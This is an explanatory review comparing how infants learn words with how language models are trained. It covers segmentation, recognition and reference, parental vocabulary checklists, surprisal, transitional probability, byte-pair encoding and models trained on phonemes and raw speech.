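# Word learning in children and in language models: segmentation, recognition and reference

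## What it is to learn a word, and what language models are trained to do

Word learning is the part of language acquisition in which a person learns what individual words sound like, what they mean and how other people use them. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, at first through diaries that parents kept of their children's speech and later through experiments and large surveys. In the last few years researchers have begun to compare it with the training of language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, place most of this work in a wider effort to use models as convenient, controllable stand-ins for human learners. They think words suit the comparison because so much data on children's words already exists. The comparison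 is difficult because "learning a word" covers several abilities in a child, while a text model is trained on a single task.

### Knowing the word "ball"

A two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can pick it out of "where's your ball gone?" and recognize it whether her mother or a stranger says it. When she hears it, she looks at the ball and not the shoe. She applies it to balls she has never seen before. She can also say it herself, and use it to get someone to throw the ball. Curtin and Graham (2025), in *English-Learning Infants' Developing Sound System Guides Their Early Word Learning*, divide the learning into steps: an infant must isolate the sound pattern, find what it stands for and link the two, store the link, and later recognize or recall it.

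Segmentation is psychologists' term for isolating words in continuous speech by finding where they begin and end. It is necessary because speakers seldom pause between words. According to *Early Word Recognition and Later Language Skills*, most of the words infants hear in their first year come inside longer utterances, and even when researchers asked parents to teach particular words, the parents rarely said those words alone.

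The infant extracts a word form, the sound of a word apart from its meaning. No two utterances of "ball" sound exactly alike, so the infant also has to treat different sounds as the same form. *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words* reviews how this ability develops. Young infants recognize very familiar words such as "Mommy" when the pitch of the voice changes, but fail with unfamiliar words. At 7.5 months they can recognize newly heard words despite such changes if they first hear the words spoken in varied ways, and by 10.5 months they cope with changes of voice, pitch and emotional tone.

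In the simplest sense, recognizing a word means identifying a form as a word one knows. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger definition, linking a form to its meaning during comprehension. The usual infant test fits this stronger definition. A child sees a ball and a shoe side by side and hears "Look at the ball!", and researchers measure the share of time she looks at the ball. To succeed, she must know the form and at least some of its meaning. An adult in a lexical decision test, who must tell real words from invented ones, can in principle succeed by knowing only the forms. Researchers describe both as tests of word knowledge, so it matters which one a model is given.

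Reference is the relation between a word and its referent, the thing or kind of thing it names. *The Role of Saliency in Learning First Words* (Wildt, Rohlfing and Scharlau, 2019) gives the classical account, in which a person uses a word to recall the concept of an object or event and bring it into the mental focus of an interaction. Most words name kinds. *Meaning as mentalization* notes that "ball" applies to any ball, while proper names pick out individuals.

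Merely associating a sound with a sight falls short of this, and much of the evidence on infants concerns association. In the Switch task, which Curtin and Graham describe, an infant watches an object move on a screen while a loudspeaker plays a new word. Once her interest drops, the experimenters swap the pairing and measure whether she looks longer. Infants of 12 to 14 months do, which shows that they can pair a sound with an object. Because nobody in the room is naming anything, the result leaves open whether they take the sound to be a name. However, infants are already selective about which sounds they pair with objects, since 12-month-olds linked objects with word-like forms such as "fep" but not with a lone consonant or with sounds like "ooh" and "shh".

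Words name kinds of things, so a child who has learned a name for one object has to extend it to others of the same kind. Experimenters test this ability separately, because an infant could pass a test on a single object by remembering that particular object. *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* reports one experiment in which ten-month-olds were taught names for single objects, and another that tested whether the same teaching would carry over to a new member of the category.

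The learner then has to retain the word. Psycholinguists call a speaker's long-term store of words the mental lexicon, and they suppose that an entry holds a word's sound, meaning and grammatical properties, such as the fact that "ball" is a noun with the plural "balls". Laboratory studies often don't test whether a new word is retained. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*, a study of 24-month-olds, did not check whether the children still knew the words later. It also presented each new word by itself beside its object. The paper borrows the phrase "the map trap" for experiments with this design, because they leave out the clutter in which children usually meet new words.

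What counts as one word is unsettled. If a child says "I ran", a listener will probably credit her with knowing the verb "to run". Ficarra and colleagues define a word, for their purposes, as a string of characters that operates as an item of vocabulary, and they concede that their framework cannot connect "ran" with "run".

### Comprehension and production

Most of the abilities described so far belong to comprehension. The words a child understands are her receptive vocabulary, and the words she says, or produces, are her expressive vocabulary. To say "ball", she must recall its sound without hearing it first and move her mouth to make it. Comprehension usually comes earlier. *Gazing Into Language Development* (Gerbrand, Wengman and Forssman, 2025) cites evidence that infants recognize some familiar words at six to nine months, while production begins at around 12 months. Curtin and Graham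 give the typical vocabulary as roughly six words at 12 months and more than 50 at 18 months.

Saying a word is also easier to detect than understanding one, because an observer can hear speech but has to infer understanding from what a child does. Belteki, Ward and colleagues (2025) note in *A Concurrent Validity Study of the Mullen Scales of Early Learning* that understanding a word is harder even to define than saying one. Frank and colleagues observe that a child too young to point at the right object may still have some representation of the word's meaning.

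### Parental checklists and Wordbank

Psychologists therefore rely heavily on parents, who watch their children all day. The standard instrument is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. It grew out of work by the psychologist Elizabeth Bates and her colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s. Marchman and Dale (2023) explain in *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories* that Bates thought parents report best when they choose from a list instead of searching their memories, and when the questions are about what the child is starting to do now.

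Most versions of the CDI come in two forms. On Words and Gestures, for ages 8 to 18 months, parents mark whether the child "understands" or "understands and says" each word. On Words and Sentences, for ages 16 to 30 months, they mark only the words the child says. The American English lists have 396 and 680 words, respectively, according to *Examining Early Vocabulary Growth Trajectories in Late Talkers*. Researchers have adapted the CDI to more than 100 languages, changing the words to suit each language and culture.

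Wordbank is an open database that pools completed checklists from many laboratories. Marchman and Dale counted more than 80,000 checklists in 38 languages in 2023, and Wordbank (2024) announced the following February that the total had passed 100,000. With this much data, researchers can study when particular words are learned as well as how particular children develop. *Children Probably Store Short Rather Than Frequent or Predictable Chunks* describes the largest English set, which covers 6,945 American children aged 16 to 30 months. For each word, the set gives the percentage of children at each month of age whose parents report that they say it. The word's age of acquisition is the age at which this percentage reaches 50%, so it describes a population, half of whom do not yet say the word at that age.

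Parents' reports have known weaknesses, and the most serious for early word learning is that parents can miss comprehension. Gerbrand and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which infants aged six to nine months looked at the right pictures, although many of their parents reported that they knew no words. Parents may also overestimate what a child knows, since they are interpreting subtle behavior. They also interpret the instructions differently. Belteki and colleagues mention that a parent may tick a word when the child uses a synonym or only attempts the word. A child who says "all gone" as one unit may get credit for "gone", because the checklist doesn't distinguish a separate word from part of a memorized phrase.

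Gatt, Camilleri and Grech (2023), in *Word usage as measured by parental checklists and language samples*, review how accurate parents' reports are for individual words. In a study of English-speaking 24-month-olds, the checklist and a picture-naming test agreed on an average of 72.5% of the words they had in common. For Maltese children aged 12 to 30 months, agreement was between 78% and 84%. Most of the mismatches in the English study were words that parents had reported but the children did not say when tested, which may mean that the parents over-reported or that the toddlers were unwilling to answer. Gatt and colleagues treat such agreement as support for the CDI, but caution that it was never meant as a full inventory. It ranks a child against others of the same age. A tick also doesn't record how often the child uses a word, so the CDI is a better measure of the words children know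 than of the words they use.

The norms used to compare one child with others also depend on which families are sampled. Marchman and Dale report that the older American norms did not represent the country's mix of education, race and ethnicity. The CDI's advisory board added more than 4,000 checklists and reweighted the sample to match the census. The new norms are generally lower, especially after 24 months, so a child who looked late under the old norms may look typical under the new ones.

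### Predicting the next token

Vocabulary checklists filled in by parents can't be used for language models, and Ficarra and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a substitute. To see what a substitute could measure, we need to know what the model does in training.

A text language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model takes as input and predicts. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. It takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next.

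Two definitions, which Ficarra and colleagues state formally, make this exact. Let *c* be a context, that is, the text so far, and *w* a word that might follow it. Write *p*(*c*) for the total probability of all texts that begin with *c*, and *p*(*cw*) for that of all texts that begin with *c* followed by *w*. The probability of the word in its context is then

*p*(*w* | *c*) = *p*(*cw*) / *p*(*c*)

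and its surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(*w* | *c*) = −log *p*(*w* | *c*)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word to which the model assigns a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "throw the ball" and each word is one token. Early in training, the model gives "throw" a probability of 1/64 as an opening word, "the" a probability of 1/2 after "throw", and "ball" a probability of 1/4 after "throw the". The surprisals are 6, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 3 bits per token. The training program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. If many such adjustments raise the probability of "ball" here to 1/2, its surprisal falls to 1 bit and the average falls to about 2.7 bits.

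Training repeats this over the whole body of text. For a text of *N* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, the quantity to be lowered is the average surprisal, which engineers call the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The training text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller (2019), in *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development*, call this kind of learning self-supervised, meaning that the learner observes the correct output in its environment without a teacher providing it.

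Average surprisal never reaches zero, since a person who says "throw the" may well say "stick" next. Some surprisal would remain even for a reader who knew English perfectly. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, similarly point out that "dog" can be unexpected in one context and expected in another, whether or not the learner knows the word. If the tokenizer splits "doggie" into "dog" and "gie", with surprisals of 3 bits and 1 bit, the whole word has a surprisal of 4 bits. But Bunzeck and Zarrieß average over the pieces, which would give 2 bits here.

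Comprehension and production are also harder to separate in a text model than in a child. To write, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model uses the same probabilities for reading and writing, and nothing in its design corresponds to the months in which an infant understands "ball" but cannot say it.

### Four kinds of model

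The language models used in research on word learning differ in the data they learn from. The large commercial models behind chatbots learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their developers then train them further on sample conversations, ratings of their answers and problems with checkable solutions. Many of these models also accept images and sound. When such a model does well on a test of word knowledge, it is hard to attribute its success to next-token prediction alone.

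For that reason many researchers train small models themselves on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. They usually use the BabyLM corpora, collections assembled for a research competition of the same name. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used the 10-million-word version, and the smallest of their models had about half a million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Researchers who train a model can also save copies during training and test each one, which gives a record of development that companies rarely publish for their products. Bunzeck and Zarrieß warn that BabyLMs "are *not* real babies" and that they model only the part of a child's learning capacity that is driven by frequency and not specific to language.

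Speech models learn from recorded audio, which has no letters or spaces and in which the same word sounds different each time. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. One common type, the contrastive model, learns to give matching images and texts similar internal representations and mismatched ones different ones, so the representation of the word "ball" ends up close to those of pictures of balls.

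### The question to be tested

Oudeyer and colleagues observe that computer models of how children match words to things often start with words already separated from speech and objects already picked out of the scene. Such models cannot explain how a child separates the words or picks out the objects. The table below gives the same account for a model trained only to predict the next token of written text. Each component must be tested separately to see whether practice at the tasks in the third column also produces the abilities in the fourth, and whether what the model acquires resembles what a child acquires.

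| Component of word learning | Text training supplies in advance | Text training rewards directly | Text training leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Spaces, punctuation and a fixed list of tokens | Predicting which token comes next, including those that start a new word | Finding boundaries in continuous sound |
| Recognizing the form | A largely uniform spelling, whoever the writer | Telling forms apart where this improves prediction | Changes of voice, pitch and accent |
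| Storage in a lexicon | A slot for every token | Retaining whatever lowers average surprisal | Any requirement of one entry per word |
| Reference | Nothing beyond the text | Predicting a word from the words around it | The things that words name |
| Generalization | Many written uses of each common word | Predicting the word in sentences not met before | Applying the word to an unfamiliar object |
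| Production | Ready-made tokens to put out | Giving high probability to the word the writer chose | Articulation, and a decision to speak |
| Use for a purpose | Records of other people's communication | Continuing a text as its writer did | A listener who responds, and something to get from them |

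## Finding word boundaries: infants, statistics and tokenizers

Speakers seldom pause between words, so a foreign language often sounds too fast to follow. Jusczyk (1999), in *How Infants Begin to Extract Words from Speech*, explains that fluent listeners hear separate words because they have learned how their language arranges its sounds and can predict word boundaries from those patterns. The patterns differ between languages, so infants have to learn them.

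Hearing words on their own would spare infants some of the work of finding word boundaries, but isolated words are rare. *The role of talker specific information in word segmentation by infants* cites a study of speech to one infant between six and nine months old. Only about 7% of the utterances were isolated words, excluding fillers, social expressions and names called to get someone's attention.

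### Cues to word boundaries in speech

Stress helps listeners find word boundaries in English. About 90% of the content words in a large sample of spoken English began with a strong syllable, one with a full vowel, so a listener who starts a new word at every strong syllable will usually be right. Jusczyk, Houston and Newsome (1999), in *The Beginnings of Word Segmentation in English-Learning Infants*, tested whether infants do this. At 7.5 months, infants who had heard "kingdom" and "hamlet" repeated on their own later listened longer to passages containing those words. Infants who had heard "guitar" and "device", which begin with a weak syllable, showed no sign of recognizing them in passages. But infants who had heard only "tar" and "vice" listened longer to the passages with "guitar" and "device". They had apparently split each word before its strong syllable. When "is" regularly followed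 "guitar", they seemed to treat "taris" as a word. By 10.5 months, infants could find words like "guitar" correctly.

Languages also restrict which sounds can stand next to each other. No English word begins with "db", so a listener who hears those consonants together can guess that a boundary falls between them. Six-month-olds listen equally long to words that follow their language's restrictions and words that break them, but nine-month-olds prefer the words that follow them. In another experiment Jusczyk describes, nine-month-olds heard invented two-syllable items. Some had a middle consonant pair that is common inside English words, such as "ft", and others had one that is more common between words, such as "vt". The infants preferred the first type. When the experimenters inserted a half-second pause between the syllables, the preference reversed, which suggests that the infants knew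 where each kind of pair usually occurs.

Finer differences in pronunciation help too. The "t" in "nitrates" does not sound quite like the "t" in "night rates". Two-month-olds can hear the difference, but infants only start using it to find words in sentences between 9 and 10.5 months of age.

A word that an infant already knows can help it find the boundaries of nearby words. An infant who knows "cat" could remove it from "See the cat" and store "see the" as one unit, until it hears "see" and "the" used separately in other sentences. Infants can also start from the edges of utterances, because the end of an utterance is always the end of a word and speakers tend to pause there.

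None of these cues is enough by itself. Unstressed syllables begin many English words, and the sequence "zn", which is rare inside words, occurs in "business". Jusczyk also points out that infants probably need a rough division of speech into word-sized pieces before they can learn which sounds usually begin and end words. He thinks stress and syllable statistics provide this first division, since infants seem to use them earlier than the other cues.

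### Recognizing words in sentences

The evidence that infants can segment speech into words comes from the headturn preference procedure. Speech plays from a loudspeaker beside a blinking light for as long as the infant looks toward the light, so looking time measures how long she chooses to listen. Jusczyk and Aslin (1995), in *Infants' detection of the sound patterns of words in fluent speech*, first played infants two words, either "cup" and "dog" or "feet" and "bike", for 30 seconds each. The infants then heard four passages of six sentences each. Two passages had one of the familiar words in every sentence, and the other two had words the infants had not heard in the first phase.

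Infants aged 7.5 months listened significantly longer to the passages with the familiar words, while six-month-olds showed no such preference. The older infants also succeeded when Jusczyk and Aslin played the passages first and the isolated words afterward, which is closer to what an infant has to do at home. In a control experiment, infants who had heard "tup" and "bawg" did not prefer the passages with "cup" and "dog", so they must have been listening for more than the vowel. In a later study, 7.5-month-olds still preferred passages with the familiar words 24 hours after hearing those words.

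### Transitional probability

These results leave open which cues the infants used. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, removed all of the usual ones except the order of the syllables. What remained was transitional probability, the probability that a particular syllable comes next given the current one:

TP(*x* → *y*) = count of *xy* / count of *x*

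In "pretty baby", the syllable "ty" often follows "pre", but many syllables besides "ba" can follow "ty". A drop in transitional probability therefore suggests a word boundary.

Take an invented language with four words, "pabi", "kudo", "tiga" and "lonu", and suppose that someone says twelve words of it without a pause:

pabikudopabitigakudolonupabikudotigapabilonukudo

The table gives the counts for all the pairs inside words and for three of those that cross a boundary.

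| Pair | Count of the pair | Count of its first syllable | Transitional probability | Where the pair falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pa–bi | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | Inside "pabi" |
| ku–do | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | Inside "kudo" |
| ti–ga | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Inside "tiga" |
| lo–nu | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Inside "lonu" |
| bi–ku | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | Across a boundary |
| ga–ku | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | Across a boundary |
| do–pa | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | Across a boundary |

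No pair that crosses a boundary has a transitional probability above 0.5. A learner who put a boundary at every drop in transitional probability would recover all twelve words.

Saffran and colleagues played a stream of this kind to 24 eight-month-olds for two minutes. Four three-syllable nonsense words repeated in random order, for a total of 180 words. A speech synthesizer produced them in a monotone with no pauses or stress. Transitional probabilities were 1.0 inside words and 0.33 between them. In the test, infants listened to the words for an average of 7.97 seconds and to "nonwords", the same syllables in a new order, for 8.85 seconds. The difference was significant, and Saffran and colleagues interpreted the longer listening to nonwords as interest in something new.

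An infant could pass that test by remembering which syllables had followed one another, because the syllables of a nonword had never occurred in that order. A second, harder experiment with another 24 infants compared words with "part-words", made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The infants had heard these sequences too, whenever the second word followed the first. They still listened longer to the part-words (7.60 seconds) than to the words (6.77 seconds).

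However, the words had also been more frequent than the part-words. With 180 words in the stream, each word occurred about 45 times and a given part-word only about 15 times. Infants might have been counting whole sequences and ignoring transitional probability. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, ruled this out by making two of the four words twice as common as the others. A part-word that straddled the two common words then occurred as often as each rare word, but had a lower transitional probability where the two words met. Infants again distinguished words from part-words, listening longer to the latter.

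Aslin and Saffran (2025) describe this research as a test of unsupervised learning, in which the learner learns from exposure alone. This makes it the infant experiment most similar to the training of a language model. Saffran and colleagues acknowledged that the 1996 experiments did not settle whether the mechanism is specific to language.

### Doubts about natural speech

The artificial streams repeated the same four words in a flat voice, and every word had the same number of syllables. In 2010 and 2012, researchers reported that the effect did not appear in some conditions where word length varied. Infants' use of the cue also changes with age. When Erik Thiessen and Jenny Saffran set syllable statistics against stress in 2003, seven-month-olds followed the statistics, while nine-month-olds followed the stress.

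Many more experiments have used natural speech, but their effects are small. Bergmann and Cristia's *Word segmentation (behavioral)* (2016), a dataset for meta-analysis, covers 69 papers and 299 natural-speech experiments with 5,699 participants. The equivalent for artificial languages, Black and Bergmann's *Statistical word segmentation* (2017), covers 31 papers and 103 experiments with 1,546 participants. Both belong to *MetaLab*, an open database of research on infants. Its organizers describe a typical study of segmentation in the native language as having 24 infants and an effect size of 0.2, meaning that average listening times to the two kinds of material differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. In the 1996 experiments with artificial speech, the averages and standard errors imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

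If the true effect size is 0.2, a study of 24 infants has only about a 15% chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test. A single experiment that finds no segmentation is therefore weak evidence that infants can't segment speech. A single success is also weak evidence if journals prefer to publish successes, and the pooled results of 25 years of statistical-learning research show signs of publication bias. Those results also show robust learning in infants, with larger effects when several cues are present. Infants can probably use syllable statistics, but it is uncertain how much they rely on them to segment speech at home.

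### Byte-pair encoding on the same stream

A common way to make tokens is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes or characters, counts every adjacent pair in a training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the engineers chose in advance.

Here is what happens on the twelve-word stream if each syllable is a starting unit and the program settles ties in favor of the pair it meets first:

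1. "Pa" + "bi" and "ku" + "do" tie at four occurrences each. The program merges the earlier pair and adds "pabi" to the vocabulary.
2. "Ku" + "do" is now the most frequent pair, so the program adds "kudo".
3. Three pairs tie at two occurrences: "pabi" + "kudo", "ti" + "ga" and "lo" + "nu". The earliest is "pabi" + "kudo", so the program adds "pabikudo".
4. "Ti" + "ga" and "lo" + "nu" still have two occurrences each. The program adds "tiga".
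5. It then adds "lonu".

After five merges the stream reads:

pabikudo | pabi | tiga | kudo | lonu | pabikudo | tiga | pabi | lonu | kudo

BPE found nine of the eleven boundaries but missed the two between "pabi" and "kudo". At step 3, "pabi" + "kudo" and "ti" + "ga" were equally frequent, so BPE, which only counts pairs, had to break a tie, although the transitional probability was 0.5 at the first join and 1.0 at the second. With one more "pabikudo" at the end of the stream, there would be no tie, and BPE would join "pabi" to "kudo" before building "tiga", even though the transitional probability from "bi" to "ku" would be only 0.6. The stream is a small version of the 1998 experiment, in which infants distinguished rare words from equally frequent part-words.

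The 1998 result is evidence against raw pair frequency, the measure BPE uses. It does not prove that infants compute transitional probability itself, because any measure that adjusts for how common the separate syllables are would also favor "tiga".

This weakness seldom matters with ordinary English text. Before BPE begins, an ordinary tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation and prevents merges across those splits, so "the ball" cannot become one token however often it occurs. Many tokenizers also attach each space to the word after it, so a token that starts with a space marks the start of a word. The text model therefore gets most word boundaries from spaces and punctuation. BPE only has to determine which words to break into smaller pieces, whereas an infant has to find the words in the first place. Written Chinese is a partial exception because it has no spaces between words.

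### From prediction errors to a lexicon

To compare models with infants, researchers have to remove the spaces from the models' text. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier items in a sequence, to predict the next letter of a text without spaces. *BabyLM's First Words* (Goriely and Buttery, 2025) describes this network as one of the first language models to predict each item from those before it. Elman noticed that the network's prediction error rose at the start of each new word.

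The reason is much the same as for transitional probability, except that the network can use more than one preceding unit. In the invented language, "bi" is certain after "pa", so its surprisal is 0 bits. After "bi", a learner who knows only the transitional probabilities would assign a surprisal of 1 bit to "ku" and 2 bits to either "ti" or "lo".

An error peak is an imperfect guide to word boundaries, because the letters "the" may be a whole word or the beginning of "theater". In *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models*, Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tried Elman's criterion with a newer recurrent network. They found it "a remarkably good heuristic" on transcripts of speech to children, but much less successful on other texts.

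A different line of work looks for the best list of words instead of judging each boundary separately. Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson developed the best-known models of this type in 2009. Their models are Bayesian, which here means that they weigh how well a proposed segmentation explains the speech against a prior preference for certain kinds of lexicon. Hu and Guo (2025), in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation*, set out the equations and reimplemented two versions. In the simpler one, the unigram model, the probability that the *i*th word is a particular word *l* is

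P(*w*ᵢ = *l* | earlier words) = (*n*ₗ + α*P*₀(*l*)) / (*i* − 1 + α)

Here *n*ₗ is the number of times *l* has already occurred, and α controls how readily the model adds new words. *P*₀(*l*) is the probability of building *l* from scratch out of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language. This probability shrinks with each added phoneme. The formula therefore favors reusing words already in the lexicon and makes long new words improbable. Some preference of this sort is necessary because a model that only had to fit its training data could store every utterance as a single word.

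The program starts with boundaries in random places, then goes through the text many times. At each position, it compares the probability of the segmentation with and without a boundary and picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. Hu and Guo discarded the first thousand passes to let the results settle. They call these models ideal learners, meaning that the models give the best result the input allows. An infant hears each sentence once and has limited memory, and the models don't show that an infant could reach the same result.

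The unigram model under-segments, leaving frequent combinations such as "what's that" as single words, because it assumes that each word is independent of the one before. Suppose "what's" occurs 20 times in a text of 1,000 words and "that" occurs 30 times. If the words were independent, "what's that" should occur about 0.6 times. If it actually occurs 15 times, the model can account for the extra occurrences only by treating "whatsthat" as a word. BPE joined "pabi" to "kudo" for a related reason, since it also had no way to represent that two words often occur together except by merging them.

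In the bigram model, each word's probability depends on the previous word, so the model can learn that "that" often follows "what's" and keep both words in its lexicon. Goldwater and colleagues found that this version segmented more accurately. Hu and Guo also found the bigram model more accurate in a much smaller test, which used the first 100 lines of a 9,790-line collection of speech to children aged 13 to 23 months.

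Kawakami and colleagues found that the Bayesian models segmented poorly when their settings were chosen to predict unseen text as well as possible. A researcher who already knows the right boundaries can choose better settings, but an infant doesn't know them. Kawakami and colleagues' own neural model, which combined a memory for strings with a penalty on long segments, segmented competitively when they tuned it for prediction alone. Giving it a picture that matched the sentence improved its segmentation further.

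### Word boundaries in models trained on phonemes

Goriely and Buttery applied Elman's idea to 31 languages, using the GPT-2 design, an early version of the architecture behind modern chatbots. They trained small models to predict the next phoneme in transcripts of speech to and around children. The transcripts marked the boundaries between utterances but not between words. The smallest models, one for each language, learned from about 20,000 words. Larger ones learned from about 180,000 words in 17 languages, 500,000 in 11 languages and 5 million in English.

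Goriely and Buttery then calculated four quantities at each position: the surprisal of the phoneme that came next, that phoneme's rank in the model's list of predictions, the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions for the next phoneme, and the probability that the utterance would end there. They placed word boundaries where a quantity peaked, passed a threshold or rose sharply. In a separate test, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a phoneme ends a word. They tested the probe only on words outside its training set.

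They scored the proposed boundaries with F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed boundaries that are right) and recall (the share of true boundaries found). On the invented stream, BPE had a precision of 9/9 and a recall of 9/11, for an F1 of 90 out of 100.

Both methods beat untrained models in every language. That comparison is essential because some untrained models scored surprisingly well, with F1 ranging from 20 for Quechua to 55 for Cantonese. The main reason is word length. Words in the data average 6.2 phonemes in Quechua and 2.4 in Cantonese, so a boundary placed at random is far more likely to be right in Cantonese. The correlation between word length and the untrained models' scores was −0.94. The probe had a similar problem. With equal numbers of word-final and word-internal phonemes, guessing should give 50% accuracy, but probes on untrained models got 51% for French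 and 68% for Italian. In Italian, 84% of words end in one of four vowels, so the phoneme alone was a good clue. Raw scores therefore can't show that one language is easier to segment than another.

Performance rose between 20,000 and 180,000 words of training and changed little after that. The probability of an utterance ending was the most successful cue, giving the best score in 17 of the 31 languages for the smallest models and 12 of the 17 at the next size. This fits the suggestion that infants could use utterance edges to learn how words end. The peak method cannot find every word boundary in sentences such as "can I help you", because "I" is a single phoneme with a boundary on each side, and two adjacent positions cannot both be peaks.

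The main result for the comparison with children is that the order of phonemes contains enough information to find many word boundaries, and that a model can learn this information from training on prediction alone. The result is weaker evidence about how infants find word boundaries. The models received a clean sequence of phonemes, but infants may not have those categories yet, and the conversion from spelling to phonemes removed accents and other natural variation. The transcripts also lack the rhythm of speech, including stress, which English-learning infants seem to rely on heavily at 7.5 months. Models trained on audio avoid some of these problems but need much more data.

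The choice of which word boundaries count as correct is also open to dispute. Goriely and Buttery used those of ordinary spelling, but young children sometimes treat a predictable phrase as one word. A model that leaves "all gone" unsplit loses points for something a two-year-old might do. Goriely and Buttery don't claim to have simulated language acquisition.

### Do tokens resemble the units people use?

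A tokenizer could still produce units like those in a person's mental lexicon, even if it finds them differently. In 2023, Lisa Beinborn and Yuval Pinter tested this by comparing how three tokenization methods split words in several languages with how quickly and accurately people responded in lexical decision tests. The Unigram method, which is separate from Goldwater's unigram model, matched human responses less well than the other two. This kind of comparison can show that a tokenizer's splits correlate with reading difficulty, but not that readers split words in the same places, since long and rare words tend to be both slower to read and more heavily split.

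Goriely and Buttery built tokens by a rule closer to the infant experiments. They merged the pair whose join was least likely, according to a phoneme model, to be the end of an utterance, whereas BPE merges the most frequent pair. They trained one language model with these tokens and another with BPE tokens. Both tokenizers had 16,000 tokens, learned from text without word boundaries. The new tokens raised the score on a test of grammar in child-directed speech from 74.7 to 85.6, with a similar gain in telling real words from invented ones. On a broader test of English grammar, the score rose only from 71.7 to 72.6. The large gains may not carry over to ordinary text, where spaces already prevent BPE's worst mistakes.

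A much larger comparison from October 2026 suggests that word-like tokens do not reliably make a model better. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, analyzed 159 models across nine languages, using 29 measures of their tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer clearly mattered, since scores on one test ranged from 36% to 82% among 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. But no measure reliably predicted which tokenizer would do best across languages, tasks and groups of models. The number of tokens that begin with a space had the strongest overall correlation, at only 0.27.

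One of their new measures is much like the statistics infants may use. A token scores highly if its characters tend to occur together and if many different characters can come before and after it. Among those 14 models, a higher average score was associated with worse performance in English (a correlation of −0.85). In a second group of models, the measure had no consistent relationship with performance. Lopardo and colleagues did not compare tokens with human word processing, so their results neither support nor refute Beinborn and Pinter's. They do mean that a tokenizer's success in a language model is poor evidence that its tokens are the units people use.

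## Learning words from raw speech

Goriely and Buttery's models learned from phonemes, so a conversion program had already sorted the sounds of speech into a small set of categories. A model that learns from recordings instead receives a series of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second, and has to find the units itself.

*Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) explains why learning words from raw speech is hard. A father's "ball" differs acoustically from a mother's, and the mother's own "ball" changes when she is tired, excited or in a hurry. Neighboring sounds blend into one another, and rooms add echoes and noise. A learner also can't simply master phonemes before starting on words, because the two depend on each other. Phonemes are the sound differences that turn one word into another, such as "bit" into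 "bat", and words consist of phonemes.

Because speech varies so much, a learner must decide which stretches of sound count as the same syllable before calculating the transitional probability between two syllables.

### An encoder and a predictor

Speech-based language models usually process raw speech in two stages. An encoder turns the audio into a string of discrete units, and a predictor then learns which unit is likely to come next, much as a text model does with tokens.

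The encoder is a neural network that also learns without labels. In contrastive predictive coding, a method from 2018, the network converts each short slice of sound into a list of numbers. It is then trained to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set that includes slices from other moments. Information about which speech sounds tend to follow which helps with this task, so the network comes to represent those sounds. It can discard random hiss, which doesn't help. A related method predicts the sound spectrum itself, and Räsänen points out that this discourages a network from discarding such details.

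A clustering program then groups similar slices and numbers the groups. One speaker's "ball" might become 17 17 17 402 402 88 88, which some systems shorten to 17 402 88 while recording how long each unit lasted. Another speaker's might become 17 399 88. The predictor receives only these numbers. Researchers can calculate a spoken word's surprisal from the surprisals of its units.

### Audiobooks and home recordings

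Since 2015, a series of competitions called the Zero Resource Speech Challenge has given researchers shared tests for "zero resource" models, which learn from recordings without transcripts or other labels. The tests have covered speech sounds, word boundaries and the difference between real and invented words.

ABX is the standard test of whether a model can tell speech sounds apart. The model is given, for example, recordings of "bat" (A) and "bit" (B), and a second recording of "bat" (X). It succeeds if its internal representation of X is closer to that of A than to that of B. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

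In 2025, Marvin Lavechin and colleagues used this test to track a two-stage model called STELA as its training data grew. They trained copies on between 50 and 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks, with the largest amount representing a child's first three years. Räsänen reports that accuracy on the training language was 75% after 50 hours and over 81% after 3,200. The model always did better on its training language, as older infants do on their native language. However, it also kept improving on the other language, while infants get worse at distinguishing many foreign sound contrasts.

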